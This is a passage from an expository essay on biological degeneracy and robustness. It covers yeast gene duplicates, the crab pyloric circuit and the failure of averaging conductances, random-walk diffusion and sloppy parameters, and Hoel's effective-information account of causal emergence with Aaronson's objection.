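A cell may survive a deletion because a duplicate of the missing gene compensates, or because a gene in a different pathway does. Duplicates arise when a cell accidentally makes an extra copy of a stretch of DNA, and at first they are identical. In *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003) compared yeast genes that have duplicates with genes that don't. Deleting a gene with a duplicate was more likely to be harmless, especially if the two had similar sequences. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

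In *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability in yeast*, Papp, Pál and Hurst (2004) tried to divide up the rest using a computer model of yeast metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and building material. The model correctly predicted the effect of 88% of the deletions they examined, so they could use it to study why the harmless ones were harmless.

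| Explanation for a harmless deletion | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The gene matters only in other conditions | 37–68% |
| A duplicate compensates | 15–28% |
| The cell reroutes its metabolism through other reactions | 4–17% |

These figures weaken the case for taking the 80% as evidence of pervasive degeneracy. In the model, the most common explanation involves no compensation, and compensation by different pathways accounts for the smallest share. But the model includes only metabolism and leaves out signalling, DNA repair and protein transport within the cell, where much of the compensation in the double-deletion map occurs. The balance may also differ between species. Kitami and Nadeau (2002) give their finding in their title, *Biochemical networking contributes more to genetic buffering in human and mouse metabolic pathways than does gene duplication*.

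The model is in some tension with the 3,300 genes that become essential when a partner is missing, since those genes evidently matter in the ordinary broth. Part of the explanation may be that "other conditions" can include conditions inside the cell. Losing one gene can leave a cell short of some nutrient or full of damaged DNA, and the cell may then need a gene that it could previously do without. Deleting both genes then kills the cell, even though the second gene was not a backup that could do the first one's job. This may be common, since more than half of the negative interactions between non-essential genes linked genes with no close functional relationship in Costanzo and colleagues' hierarchy.

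In *Backup without redundancy*, Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007) also estimated the contribution of duplicates at about 25%, using maps of genetic interactions. They then compared how the two genes in each pair responded to stress and which other genes they interacted with. Even pairs that could compensate for each other usually had different profiles, so neither gene could fully replace the other. By the definitions used here, such duplicates are degenerate rather than redundant.

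Evolution gives a reason to expect this. If two genes had exactly the same function in every condition, and one copy produced enough protein, a mutation that destroyed the other would do no harm. Selection would not remove the mutation, and one copy would eventually decay. A duplicate lasts longer if it also has its own function, and its ability to replace the other copy can then persist as a side effect. It may also last because the cell needs a large amount of the product, which is Papp and colleagues' explanation for why yeast has kept many of its duplicated enzymes. In either case, selection need not have favoured the backup for its own sake.

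### From robustness to evolvability

The systems scientist James Whitacre has argued that degeneracy not only protects organisms from damage but also increases their *evolvability*, the capacity to produce inherited variation that selection can use. One might expect the opposite, because robust organisms resist change and evolution requires it. Whitacre's explanation is that when other parts compensate for a mutation, it has no immediate effect and can spread through a population by chance. Individuals that look and behave alike then come to differ in their genes, and the next mutation may produce one new trait in some of them and a different one in others.

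This works better if the overlapping parts are different. Mutations in spare copies mostly produce variations on what the organism already has, whereas parts that share one job but differ in others provide more ways to recombine abilities. In *Degeneracy: a design principle for achieving robustness and evolvability* (2010), Whitacre and Bender simulated both arrangements. They explored the genetic variants that preserved a system's performance and counted the distinct new sets of traits one mutation away from any of them. The degenerate systems tended to reach far more new sets of traits than the redundant ones, often by orders of magnitude. Neither the number of harmless variants nor the way they were connected explained the difference.

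These simulations show that the mechanism can work, and that equally robust systems can differ greatly in the new traits they can develop. But many of those traits may not be useful, and Whitacre and Bender built the overlapping abilities into the model's proteins. The simulations therefore cannot be used to estimate how often this happened in yeast, or how far selection produced the overlap. It is also unknown whether degeneracy is a primary source of robustness in real organisms.

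### A measure of degeneracy

To answer such questions, we would need to measure how degenerate a system is. *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) proposes a way to do this using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle the outcome of a fair coin toss.

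Take a system X with n parts and an output O. For every group of k parts, the experimenter injects random noise into the group and measures the mutual information between the group and the output. The noise is there because mutual information has no direction. As Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, explain, it cannot by itself distinguish a part that influences the output from one that the output influences. If I(k) is the average over all groups of k parts, and I(n) is the value for the entire system, then degeneracy is

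D = [I(1) − (1/n) I(n)] + [I(2) − (2/n) I(n)] + … + [I(n) − (n/n) I(n)].

If each part contributed equally and separately, a group of k of the n parts would carry k/n of the total information, and every bracketed term would be zero. Degeneracy is positive when small groups carry more than their proportional share. For two parts A and B, the formula reduces to ½(I(A) + I(B) − I(AB)), where I(AB) is the information they carry together.

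The simplest way to see what this means is to leave the injected noise aside and let each part be a fair coin.

| What the output depends on | I(A) | I(B) | I(AB) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping: A and B always match, and the output is their common value | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Independent: A and B are separate coins, and the output reports both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only joint: A and B are separate coins, and the output reports whether they match | 0 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

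In the last row, seeing one coin tells us nothing about whether the two match, so all of the information is in the combination.

Tononi and colleagues measured redundancy separately, as the sum of the information each part carries about the output minus the information the whole system carries about it. With two parts, redundancy is always twice the degeneracy, so comparing the two measures cannot distinguish a pair of identical copies from a pair of different mechanisms. With three parts, the ratio can vary. If all three carry the same bit and the output is that bit, redundancy is 2 and degeneracy is 1. Suppose instead that the output is two independent bits, and that the parts carry the first bit, the second bit, and whether the two match. Any two parts are then enough to work out the whole output, and redundancy and degeneracy are both 1. Both systems can lose any one part without losing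 information about the output, but in the second system each part carries different information.

When the noise is reintroduced, the result depends on what happens to the rest of the system. One example is the output that shows whether A and B match. If the experimenter randomises A while holding B fixed, A alone determines the output and carries 1 bit. The same is true of B when A is fixed. Randomising both at once also gives 1 bit, so the degeneracy is now ½ instead of −½, even though the parts still don't overlap and only the test has changed.

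Kocaoglu and Alexander found another complication when they applied the measure to simple models of gene regulation, networks of ten nodes that switch on or off according to logical rules. In the standard version of the model, cutting connections increased degeneracy, as if damage had created backups. They suspected that isolated nodes that never changed state were distorting the measure. When they gave every node a small chance of switching at random, cutting connections reduced degeneracy, as one would expect. Values for individual networks and group sizes were sometimes negative, though the averages were positive.

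Whitacre's 2010 review *Degeneracy: a link between evolvability, robustness and complexity in biological systems* reports that in Tononi and colleagues' models, increasing degeneracy always brought a large increase in complexity, which was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together. These models were small simulated networks, but yeast has 6,000 genes. Testing every group of them is infeasible, and testing even a sample of larger groups would require strains with many simultaneous mutations.

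## The crab's stomach rhythm: different circuits, same output

Yeast has too many genes for anyone to test every combination. Crabs and lobsters have a much smaller system to study, a circuit of about a dozen neurons. It is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells on the stomach, and produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives the muscles that filter food. Biologists have mapped the circuit's connections and can record its output directly.

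The yeast experiments tested whether one gene can replace another in the same cell. In the crab, the alternatives are whole combinations of settings. Healthy crabs have the same types of neuron connected in the same pattern, but settings such as the number of each kind of channel in a neuron and the strength of each connection can differ between animals. If very different combinations produce the same rhythm, measuring one setting at a time may reveal little about the rhythm.

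### How the circuit produces its rhythm

A neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when the voltage across its membrane rises far enough. Ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Sodium channels generally raise the voltage, and potassium channels lower it. A channel type's conductance is how easily current flows through it, and the maximum conductance depends largely on how many channels of that type the cell has.

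At a synapse, one neuron opens channels in another. The current through them is

I = g × s × (V − E),

where g is the strength of the synapse (its maximum conductance), s rises from 0 towards 1 as the sending neuron becomes active, V is the receiving neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it.

The rhythm has three beats, named after the neurons that fire them: PD, LP and PY. One AB neuron and two PD neurons form a pacemaker that fires bursts of spikes on its own. The synapses in the circuit are all inhibitory, so each pacemaker burst silences the single LP neuron and the five to eight PY neurons. When the burst ends, the LP and PY neurons rebound and fire. LP fires first, partly because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one. PY follows, and then the pacemaker starts the next cycle. In lobsters, a cycle takes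 about 1.5 seconds.

### A search through 20 million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used simulations to find out how precisely an animal would have to set its conductances and synapses to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three cells by treating the pacemaker as one cell and all the PY neurons as another, with LP as the third. For each cell they chose several versions from an existing database of almost 1.7 million model neurons. The versions had different conductances, but each behaved like a real neuron of its type does when isolated from the circuit. They used five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs, giving 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells.

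The model has seven synapses. Four connect to the pacemaker or LP, and Prinz and colleagues gave each of them five possible strengths: 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens. The three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. At 0 a synapse does nothing, and at 100 it almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage while it is active. The total number of circuits was therefore

150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000.

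They simulated all of them, which took several months on a computer cluster, and applied two tests. A circuit was "pyloric-like" if its three cells burst in the right order in every cycle, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst and with LP starting and stopping before PY. To count as "pyloric", it also had to be within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters on each of 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. For example, a cycle could last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds.

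| Circuits | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of cells appeared among the pyloric circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. The choice of pacemaker largely determined the length of the cycle. A few settings therefore give some information about the rhythm when measured alone, but most give very little.

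The lobsters' ranges are wide, so two circuits could pass the test and still produce quite different rhythms. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and looked for others that differed from each by less than 10% on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively. Within each group, the strengths of most synapses still varied over the full range.

The 2.2% is a share of the points on a coarse grid and doesn't measure how often working circuits would arise in nature. The model also leaves out two types of neuron and the neuromodulators, chemicals that change how the circuit behaves. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under a variety of neuromodulators. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned the evidence that real circuits vary so widely, including whether databases of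 models are a suitable way to study the issue. Measurements are needed to show whether any animal has an arrangement that works in simulation.

### How much real animals vary

In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in the same identifiable neuron in 22 crabs. The largest value was 3.1 times the smallest for one conductance, 4.0 times for another and 2.9 times for the third. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) gives a two- to sixfold range for many of the properties that matter to the circuit.

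Some of this spread must be measurement error, and the whole spread is much smaller than the hundredfold range of synapse strengths in the simulations. The conductances also don't all vary independently. *In hot water*, a news article about this research in The Transmitter, reports that the ratios between certain kinds of channel stay stable from crab to crab. So real crabs probably use only a small fraction of the circuits that would work. But even a threefold difference can cause trouble for someone trying to model a typical crab.

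### Failure of averaging

Modelers usually build such a model by measuring each conductance in many animals and using the averages. Suppose a neuron works properly when the product of two of its conductances is close to 4. One animal has the values (1, 4) and another has (4, 1), so both neurons work. Their average is (2.5, 2.5), but a model neuron with those values does not work because their product is 6.25. The workable settings form a curved band, and the average of two points on a curve is generally not on the curve. Measuring more animals would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong values.

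Golowasch and colleagues simulated 2,000 model neurons, each with five conductances chosen at random. They found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. When they built a new neuron with the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

This happens because a second spike requires both enough sodium conductance to produce it and enough of a certain potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A neuron with too little of either fires only once. One of the single-spike neurons had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. A neuron halfway between them would have 225 and 60, which may well be enough of both. On a graph of the two conductances, the single-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis, and their average falls in the space between the arms. Of 500 further models drawn from within about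 one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike.

Averaging often works, as it did for the model neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. It fails when the average lies outside the region of workable settings, but experimenters can't tell from the usual statistics when this has happened. Neither the sodium nor the potassium values showed two distinct groups when plotted separately. The L appeared only when Golowasch and colleagues plotted both values for each neuron, so experimenters need to measure several conductances in the same cell, which is technically difficult. In the example with products, averaging the logarithms would have given (2, 2), which works, but only someone who already knew the shape of the band would know to do this.

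The average effect of removing a part can mislead in the same way. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, imagines testing a drug that blocks one kind of potassium channel. The drug might weaken the rhythm on average but do nothing in an animal whose circuit barely depends on that channel. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (2024) reports that blocking a current called I_h in real crabs had effects that varied substantially between animals, probably because some combinations of currents rely on I_h more than others. Because crabs' circuits differ, removing the same current is a slightly different experiment in each animal, whereas geneticists can repeat a deletion in yeast cells that are nearly identical genetically.

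### Regulation towards a target

Millions of settings work, but many more do not. The leading proposal for how a crab finds one that works is that its neurons adjust their own conductances until their activity reaches a target. Calcium enters a neuron when the neuron is active, so the calcium level inside can reflect recent activity. The neuron could then make more of the channels that excite it when its calcium is too low, and fewer when it is too high.

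Suppose a cell's activity is the product of two conductances and its target is 4. While its activity is below the target, the cell adds to both conductances at the same rate. A cell that starts at (0, 3) stops at (1, 4), one that starts at (3, 0) stops at (4, 1), and one that starts at (0, 0) stops at (2, 2). All three end with the same activity but different conductances, because they started in different places. Anyone who knows the target can predict each cell's final activity without measuring either conductance. If real neurons work like this, their activity follows a simple rule even though their conductances look haphazard.

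There is good evidence for some kind of regulation. When researchers cut off the supply of neuromodulators from the rest of the nervous system, the pyloric rhythm usually stops but later returns without further intervention. In *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal of neuromodulators* (2023), recovery took about a day.

It is less clear that the cells regulate activity itself. Prinz and colleagues noted that neurons in this circuit can also change one conductance to offset a change in another through a mechanism that does not depend on activity. Compensation alone therefore does not show that a cell has an activity target.

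In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) found evidence against one simple version of the proposal, in which the cells have a target frequency. They kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks, then removed the ganglia and recorded the rhythm over a range of temperatures. The rhythm is more than twice as fast at 19 °C as at 7 °C, so cells with a target frequency should have slowed down during their weeks in warm water. The warm-water crabs' rhythm should then have been slower than the cold-water crabs' at any given test temperature. It was not, although lobsters' heart rates do shift in this way. Tang and colleagues suggested that the target might be the three-beat pattern instead of its frequency.

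That suggestion raises a further problem. Each cell can sense its own calcium, but the order of the three bursts is a property of the whole circuit. Prinz and colleagues had already asked whether rules that operate within single cells could keep a circuit stable, or whether the animal also needs feedback, for example from its muscles. Modellers are still working on this. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) studies the question with small artificial circuits that produce similar pyloric rhythms, even though seven of their 15 settings ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (2026) combines a calcium target with a second controller for neuromodulation in a five-neuron model of the crab's stomach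 rhythms. Such models can show that a rule would be sufficient, but nobody has yet shown which rule the crab uses.

### Circuits that differ when heated

The experiment by Tang and colleagues also provides some of the best evidence that the crabs' circuits differ. Temperature is a demanding test because warming speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts, so processes that balance each other at one temperature may not at another.

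As the temperature rose from 7 to 23 °C, the circuits of all 32 crabs behaved much alike. The rhythm became about four times as fast, but each neuron started and stopped firing at nearly the same fraction of the cycle. Above 23 °C, the circuits began to fail, or "crash", in different ways. In some, LP fell silent while the other neurons kept bursting. In others, PD and LP stopped while PY fired continuously. Some alternated between a normal rhythm and none, and a few were still working well at 31 °C.

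The rhythm returned when the cells cooled, so the heat had not simply destroyed them. When Tang and colleagues heated the same ganglion again, the second crash could look very similar to the first, which suggests that the way the rhythm failed depended on the animal and not on chance. They argued that circuits with nearly identical settings should all have failed in roughly the same way.

This evidence is indirect because they inferred the differences in conductance from the crashes. The crabs might instead have had similar numbers of channels that responded differently to heat. A reviewer of *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), a modelling study, called such variation in heat response a "critical yet dubious assumption", and suspected that many sets of conductances would work over the full temperature range without it. The conductance measurements also make Tang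 and colleagues' explanation more likely, but a conclusive test would require measuring the conductances and the crash in the same animal.

The crashes also show the limits of describing the circuit by its rhythm alone. Two crabs can have the same rhythm at 11 °C, which is enough to predict that their rhythms will still be similar at 20 °C, but not what either will do at 31 °C. This coarser description has something like its own law, but only within the range of conditions crabs normally experience.

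Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, found that the rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, about a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. Sensitivity varied greatly from crab to crab, which Haley and colleagues thought was likely due to differences in underlying conductances.

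The two stresses also interact. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed ganglia in steps of 2 °C in normal, acidic and alkaline saline. The rhythms looked much the same until shortly before they crashed, which happened at lower temperatures in the acidic and alkaline saline. This resembles the "double hit" in yeast, where a drug reveals the effect of a deletion that had seemed harmless. A circuit in acidic water can appear normal but be less able to tolerate a second stress.

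Simulations let researchers change the settings directly. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) examined 100 model circuits that produced similar rhythms from widely different conductances. Changes to the synapses disrupted the circuits less than changes to the neurons' own channels. This fits the 2004 search, in which synapse strengths could vary enormously but the choice of pacemaker constrained the speed. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (2026) used a more general model neuron and found that changing the surrounding potassium can separate cells that had behaved alike, although some pairs with different settings remain similar. A difference that stays hidden under one new condition may therefore appear under another.

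### From the dish to the animal

Most of these experiments used ganglia in a dish, and a living crab has other ways to cope. Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015), in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, studied the neighbouring circuit that controls chewing. A modest rise in temperature stopped the isolated circuit's rhythm, but activating neurons that supply neuromodulators from outside the circuit restored it. Failures in a dish may therefore overstate how fragile the circuit is in a living crab.

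Long exposure to heat also changes the circuits. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, crabs kept in warm water had more reliable rhythms at 31 °C than crabs kept in cold water, although the speeds of the two groups' rhythms had been indistinguishable at moderate temperatures. The Transmitter reports that Mara Rue, then a graduate student in Eve Marder's laboratory, tried to crash one crab's circuit with heat and found it still firing rhythmically at 40 °C. She and Marder checked about 20 years of the laboratory's data and found that circuits crashed at higher temperatures on average when the ocean had been warmer. The crabs may have adjusted, or the less resilient ones may have died before anyone caught them.

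The neurophysiologist Wolfgang Stein found that crabs kept at extreme temperatures varied less in how their circuits crashed, and told The Transmitter that such animals probably "have fewer solutions available". This would follow if each added condition rules out some combinations that would otherwise work. A circuit's degeneracy therefore depends on how many conditions it has to work in, and a count made under one favorable condition, like the 452,516 circuits in the simulations, will tend to be too high.

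Whether the output stays the same also depends on what counts as the output. Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system in the crab, Cancer borealis*, simultaneously recorded the motor nerves and the stomach muscles' voltage and contractions. As the temperature rose, the nerves kept their rhythm, but the contractions weakened and failed first. The muscles could still contract when stimulated with a high concentration of potassium, so the heat had not disabled them. Warming had moved their voltage further from the level at which they contract.

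Jacquerie and colleagues then stimulated warm muscles at two speeds. The slow rhythm of a cold crab produced weak contractions, and the faster rhythm of a warm crab partly restored them. The speed increase that Tang and colleagues observed therefore helps to keep the stomach moving. A circuit that kept the same frequency at every temperature would look more robust in nerve recordings, but would probably move the stomach less effectively.

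## A random walk and a four-state network: when a coarser description has its own law

Crabs with different conductances can share a rhythm, but nobody has a formula for which combinations of conductances produce it. Such a formula exists for some simpler systems in physics, such as a random walk, in which a walker starts at 0 on a line of numbered sites and takes repeated random steps. Two walkers can follow quite different rules and still spread out in the same way, and a few lines of algebra show why.

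### Two walkers and one law

A steady walker moves one site at every step, left or right with probability 1/2 each. A hesitant walker stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps two sites, left or right with probability 1/8 each. Both are equally likely to move left or right, so the variance of a step is the average of its square. That is 1 for the steady walker and 4 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/8 = 1 for the hesitant one. The variances of independent steps add, so after 100 steps both walkers have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

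The similarity extends to the whole distribution. Let p(x, t) be the probability that the walker is at site x after t steps, and q(k) the probability of a step of length k. To reach x at the next step, the walker must have been at x − k and then moved by k, so

p(x, t + 1) = Σ q(k) p(x − k, t),

where the sum runs over all possible steps. After many steps, p changes only gradually along the line, provided we average neighbouring sites (at any moment, each walker can be only on every other site). We can then approximate p(x − k, t) by p − kp′ + ½k²p″, where p′ is the slope of p and p″ its curvature. Over all possible steps, k averages to 0 and k² to 1, which leaves

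p(x, t + 1) − p(x, t) ≈ ½ p″(x, t).

This is the diffusion equation, which also describes ink spreading in still water. Its solution here is a bell curve with variance t. The solution depends on the step rule only through the mean and variance of a step, which are the same for both walkers.

| | Steady walker | Hesitant walker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being at site 0 after 1 step | 0% | 75% |
| Chance of being at site 0 after 100 steps | 7.96% | 7.99% |
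| Standard deviation after 100 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Excess kurtosis after 1 step | −2 | 1 |
| Excess kurtosis after 100 steps | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Farthest possible site after 100 steps | 100 | 200 |

Excess kurtosis measures one way a distribution's shape differs from a bell curve, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. For a sum of n independent steps, it is the single-step value divided by n, so this difference between the walkers shrinks as they take more steps.

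The mean and variance together have their own law in the exact sense defined earlier. Each step adds 0 to the mean and 1 to the variance, and nothing else about the distribution affects either number. The bell curve, however, is an approximation, and a poor one after one step. Even after 100 steps, it gives the steady walker a tiny chance of being beyond site 100, which is impossible.

The step rule also can't be recovered from the diffusion law. Suppose someone records the positions of many walkers of one kind after 100 steps and tries to infer their rule from the kurtosis. The two possible values differ by 0.03, and the sampling error with N walkers is about √(24/N), so it takes more than 100,000 walkers for the difference to be twice the error. After a single step, one walker is enough. One walker is also enough after 101 steps if the observer can distinguish odd sites from even ones,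 because the steady walker must then be on an odd site and the hesitant walker is always on an even one. Hiding the rule therefore requires both many steps and an observer who can't tell odd sites from even ones.

In the random walk, unlike in the crab, averaging is safe. Among rules with no preferred direction, the variance is Σ q(k)k², which is linear in the probabilities, so the average of two rules with variance 1 also has variance 1. A one-step model also works, because one can calculate the diffusion constant from separate measurements of the step probabilities. So the existence of a higher-level law does not imply that studying the parts must fail.

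The derivation requires independent steps with finite variance. If the chance of a jump of length L falls only as fast as 1/L², the variance is infinite. The walker's position then depends mainly on its few largest jumps, and the distribution of that position never approaches a bell curve.

### Which parameters still matter

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies how details like these lose their importance. Each particle in its model can stay put or hop one, two or three sites to either side, and seven parameters set the probabilities of these moves. The parameters all start at 1/7, but they can be changed so that they no longer add up to 1, and then particles multiply or disappear.

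Machta and colleagues used a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix, g. If the parameters change by small amounts δθ, then

ds² = Σ g(μ, ν) δθ(μ) δθ(ν)

measures how easily an observer could distinguish the new model from the old one. The sum runs over all pairs of parameters μ and ν. The matrix has seven eigenvectors, which are combinations of the parameters, and the eigenvalue of each shows how sensitive the observations are to that combination. Physicists call a combination stiff if its eigenvalue is large and sloppy if it is small.

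After one step, the number of particles at each site directly measures one parameter, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. With more steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The rate at which particles multiply becomes easier to measure. So does any drift to one side, because drift moves the centre of the cloud of particles in proportion to time, while the cloud's width grows only with the square root of time. The diffusion constant becomes harder to measure, and finer details of the cloud's shape, such as skewness and kurtosis, fade much faster.

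This explains why the diffusion equation applies so widely. If there is drift and the number of particles is constant, drift dominates, as it does for a small particle sinking through honey. If symmetry rules out drift, diffusion dominates. Random motion always produces some diffusion, so the finer details never dominate. Machta and colleagues point out that the angle between the bonds of a water molecule cannot be inferred from a diffusion measurement and is not needed to predict diffusion.

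They also noted that no such hierarchy should appear if experiments measure one parameter at a time. The parameters can then be equally easy to measure, even though the collective behaviour depends on only a few combinations of them. A complete list of separately measured parts may be accurate without indicating which details matter to the whole.

Their second model, the Ising model, represents a magnet as a grid of "spins", each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. Near a critical temperature, fluctuations occur at every size, from single spins to the whole grid, so unlike the walkers' steps, they don't average out at any scale. Machta and colleagues gave a 64 × 64 grid 13 parameters: an external magnetic field and the strengths of 12 couplings between nearby spins. They then repeatedly hid half of the remaining spins and recalculated the Fisher information from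 the rest.

Hiding spins can only remove information, so no eigenvalue can grow. Most shrank at every stage, but the two associated with the external field and the difference between the actual and critical temperatures barely changed. At large scales near the critical point, the same two-parameter description also applies to liquids turning into gases and pairs of liquids about to separate. It is a poor description of individual spins, even in a magnet.

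Physicists can derive both of these coarse laws because they observe the systems at a much larger scale than that of the parts. Many other fields lack this separation of scales, and Machta and colleagues accept that models in those fields cannot be coarsened in the same systematic way. But the same hierarchy of stiff and sloppy parameter combinations appears in models of radioactive decay, a signalling pathway in cells and an artificial neural network. Measuring the sloppiest combination that Machta and colleagues plotted would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest. A later review, *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), describes how the study of sloppiness began as a practical exercise in fitting parameters and grew into a geometrical approach to simplifying models.

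The method is limited in the biological cases because it needs a working model of the system, and because the Fisher matrix describes only small changes around one setting of the parameters. For the model crab neurons whose workable settings formed an L, the matrix would show which small changes are harmless at one point of the L, but not that a very different neuron at the end of the other arm also works.

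### Effective information

The walkers' law is a coarse description that leaves out most of the parameters. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression. Simon's description of a building by one temperature per room leaves out most of the states instead. The paper calls this state-space compression and defines it as a case where a coarse description of the states predicts the future, or whatever else matters for a task, better than the microscopic components do.

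That definition is puzzling, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, recounts how he and two colleagues proposed a measure in 2013 by which the coarse description can nevertheless come out ahead. Effective information, or EI, is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. If C is the present state (the cause) and E the next one (the effect), then

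EI = H(E) − H(E | C).

The entropy H(E) measures uncertainty about the next state when the present state is unknown, and H(E | C) measures the uncertainty that remains once the present state is known. Entropy is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, in bits.

Take a network with four states, in which states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. The present state always determines the next one, so H(E | C) is zero. If the experimenter chooses among the four states with equal probability, the next state is 1 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4. Therefore

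EI = ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits.

Now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and rename state 4 as B. A leads to A, and B leads to B. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives

EI = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

By this measure, the description with two states is more informative than the one with four. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence.

To show where the increase comes from, he splits EI into parts. For a system with n states,

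determinism = 1 − H(E | C)/log₂ n,

causal degeneracy = 1 − H(E)/log₂ n,

EI = (determinism − causal degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 when each cause has only one possible effect. Causal degeneracy is 0 when every effect is equally common, and rises towards 1 as more causes lead to the same effect.

| | Four states | Two merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 1 | 1 |
| Causal degeneracy | 0.594 | 0 |
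| Determinism minus causal degeneracy | 0.406 | 1 |
| log₂ n | 2 | 1 |
| EI in bits | 0.811 | 1 |

Merging halves log₂ n, the last factor, but more than doubles the difference it multiplies. Degeneracy usually helps an organism, but in Hoel's theory causal degeneracy counts against a description, because someone who sees the network in state 1 cannot tell which of three states came before.

Merging can also remove noise. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to any one of the three with equal probability, while state 4 still leads to itself. Causal degeneracy is now zero, because all four effects are equally common, but determinism has fallen to 0.406. EI is again 0.811 bits, and merging the three states again raises it to 1 bit, because the next state after any of the three is certain to be one of them, even though which one is unpredictable. In *now published my new theory of emergence*,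 Hoel compares this with error correction, the coding that lets a phone recover a message from a noisy signal.

In both versions the merged description has its own law, because every state in A leads to A with certainty. This is clear without calculating EI. The calculation is supposed to show that the coarse level also does causal work that the detailed level does not.

### The same numbers with matching weights

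The two EI values come from different experiments. Choosing equally among the four states puts the system in A three-quarters of the time, whereas choosing equally between A and B puts it in A half the time. If we instead give A and B weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the experiments match, and the merged network's EI is ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits, the same as before merging.

We can also match them the other way, by giving states 1, 2 and 3 a weight of 1/6 each and state 4 a weight of 1/2. The detailed network then carries 1 bit.

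| Probability of choosing states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information with four states | Information with two merged states |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Merging states changes nothing within each row. Causal emergence appears only if we compare the detailed description in the first row with the merged one in the second, so the whole gain of 0.189 bits comes from changing how often the experimenter chooses state 4.

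The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, using a network with eight states. Seven of them lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself, which gives about 0.54 bits in the detailed description and 1 bit after merging. He called the gain "a normalization issue" and argued that a fair comparison must derive the coarse probabilities from the detailed ones. Under that condition, the detailed state in any system predicts the future at least as well as the coarse state, because the coarse state can be calculated from the detailed one.

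Aaronson accepted that higher-level explanations can be useful and true. He wrote that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that a good account of why American air travel has become so bad would mention economics or politics and leave out quarks. But he argued that none of this should trouble a reductionist. He also considered the suggestion, made in Hoel's earlier work, that the coarse states might occur with equal probability in nature. They might, but they could also follow many other distributions.

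Hoel wrote *a primer on causal emergence* in response to this objection, which he attributes to a misunderstanding of the theory. His main defence, repeated in his recent papers, is that each level should have its own experiments. For example, to find out whether a switch controls a light, we try the switch in both positions, without weighting each position by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to it.

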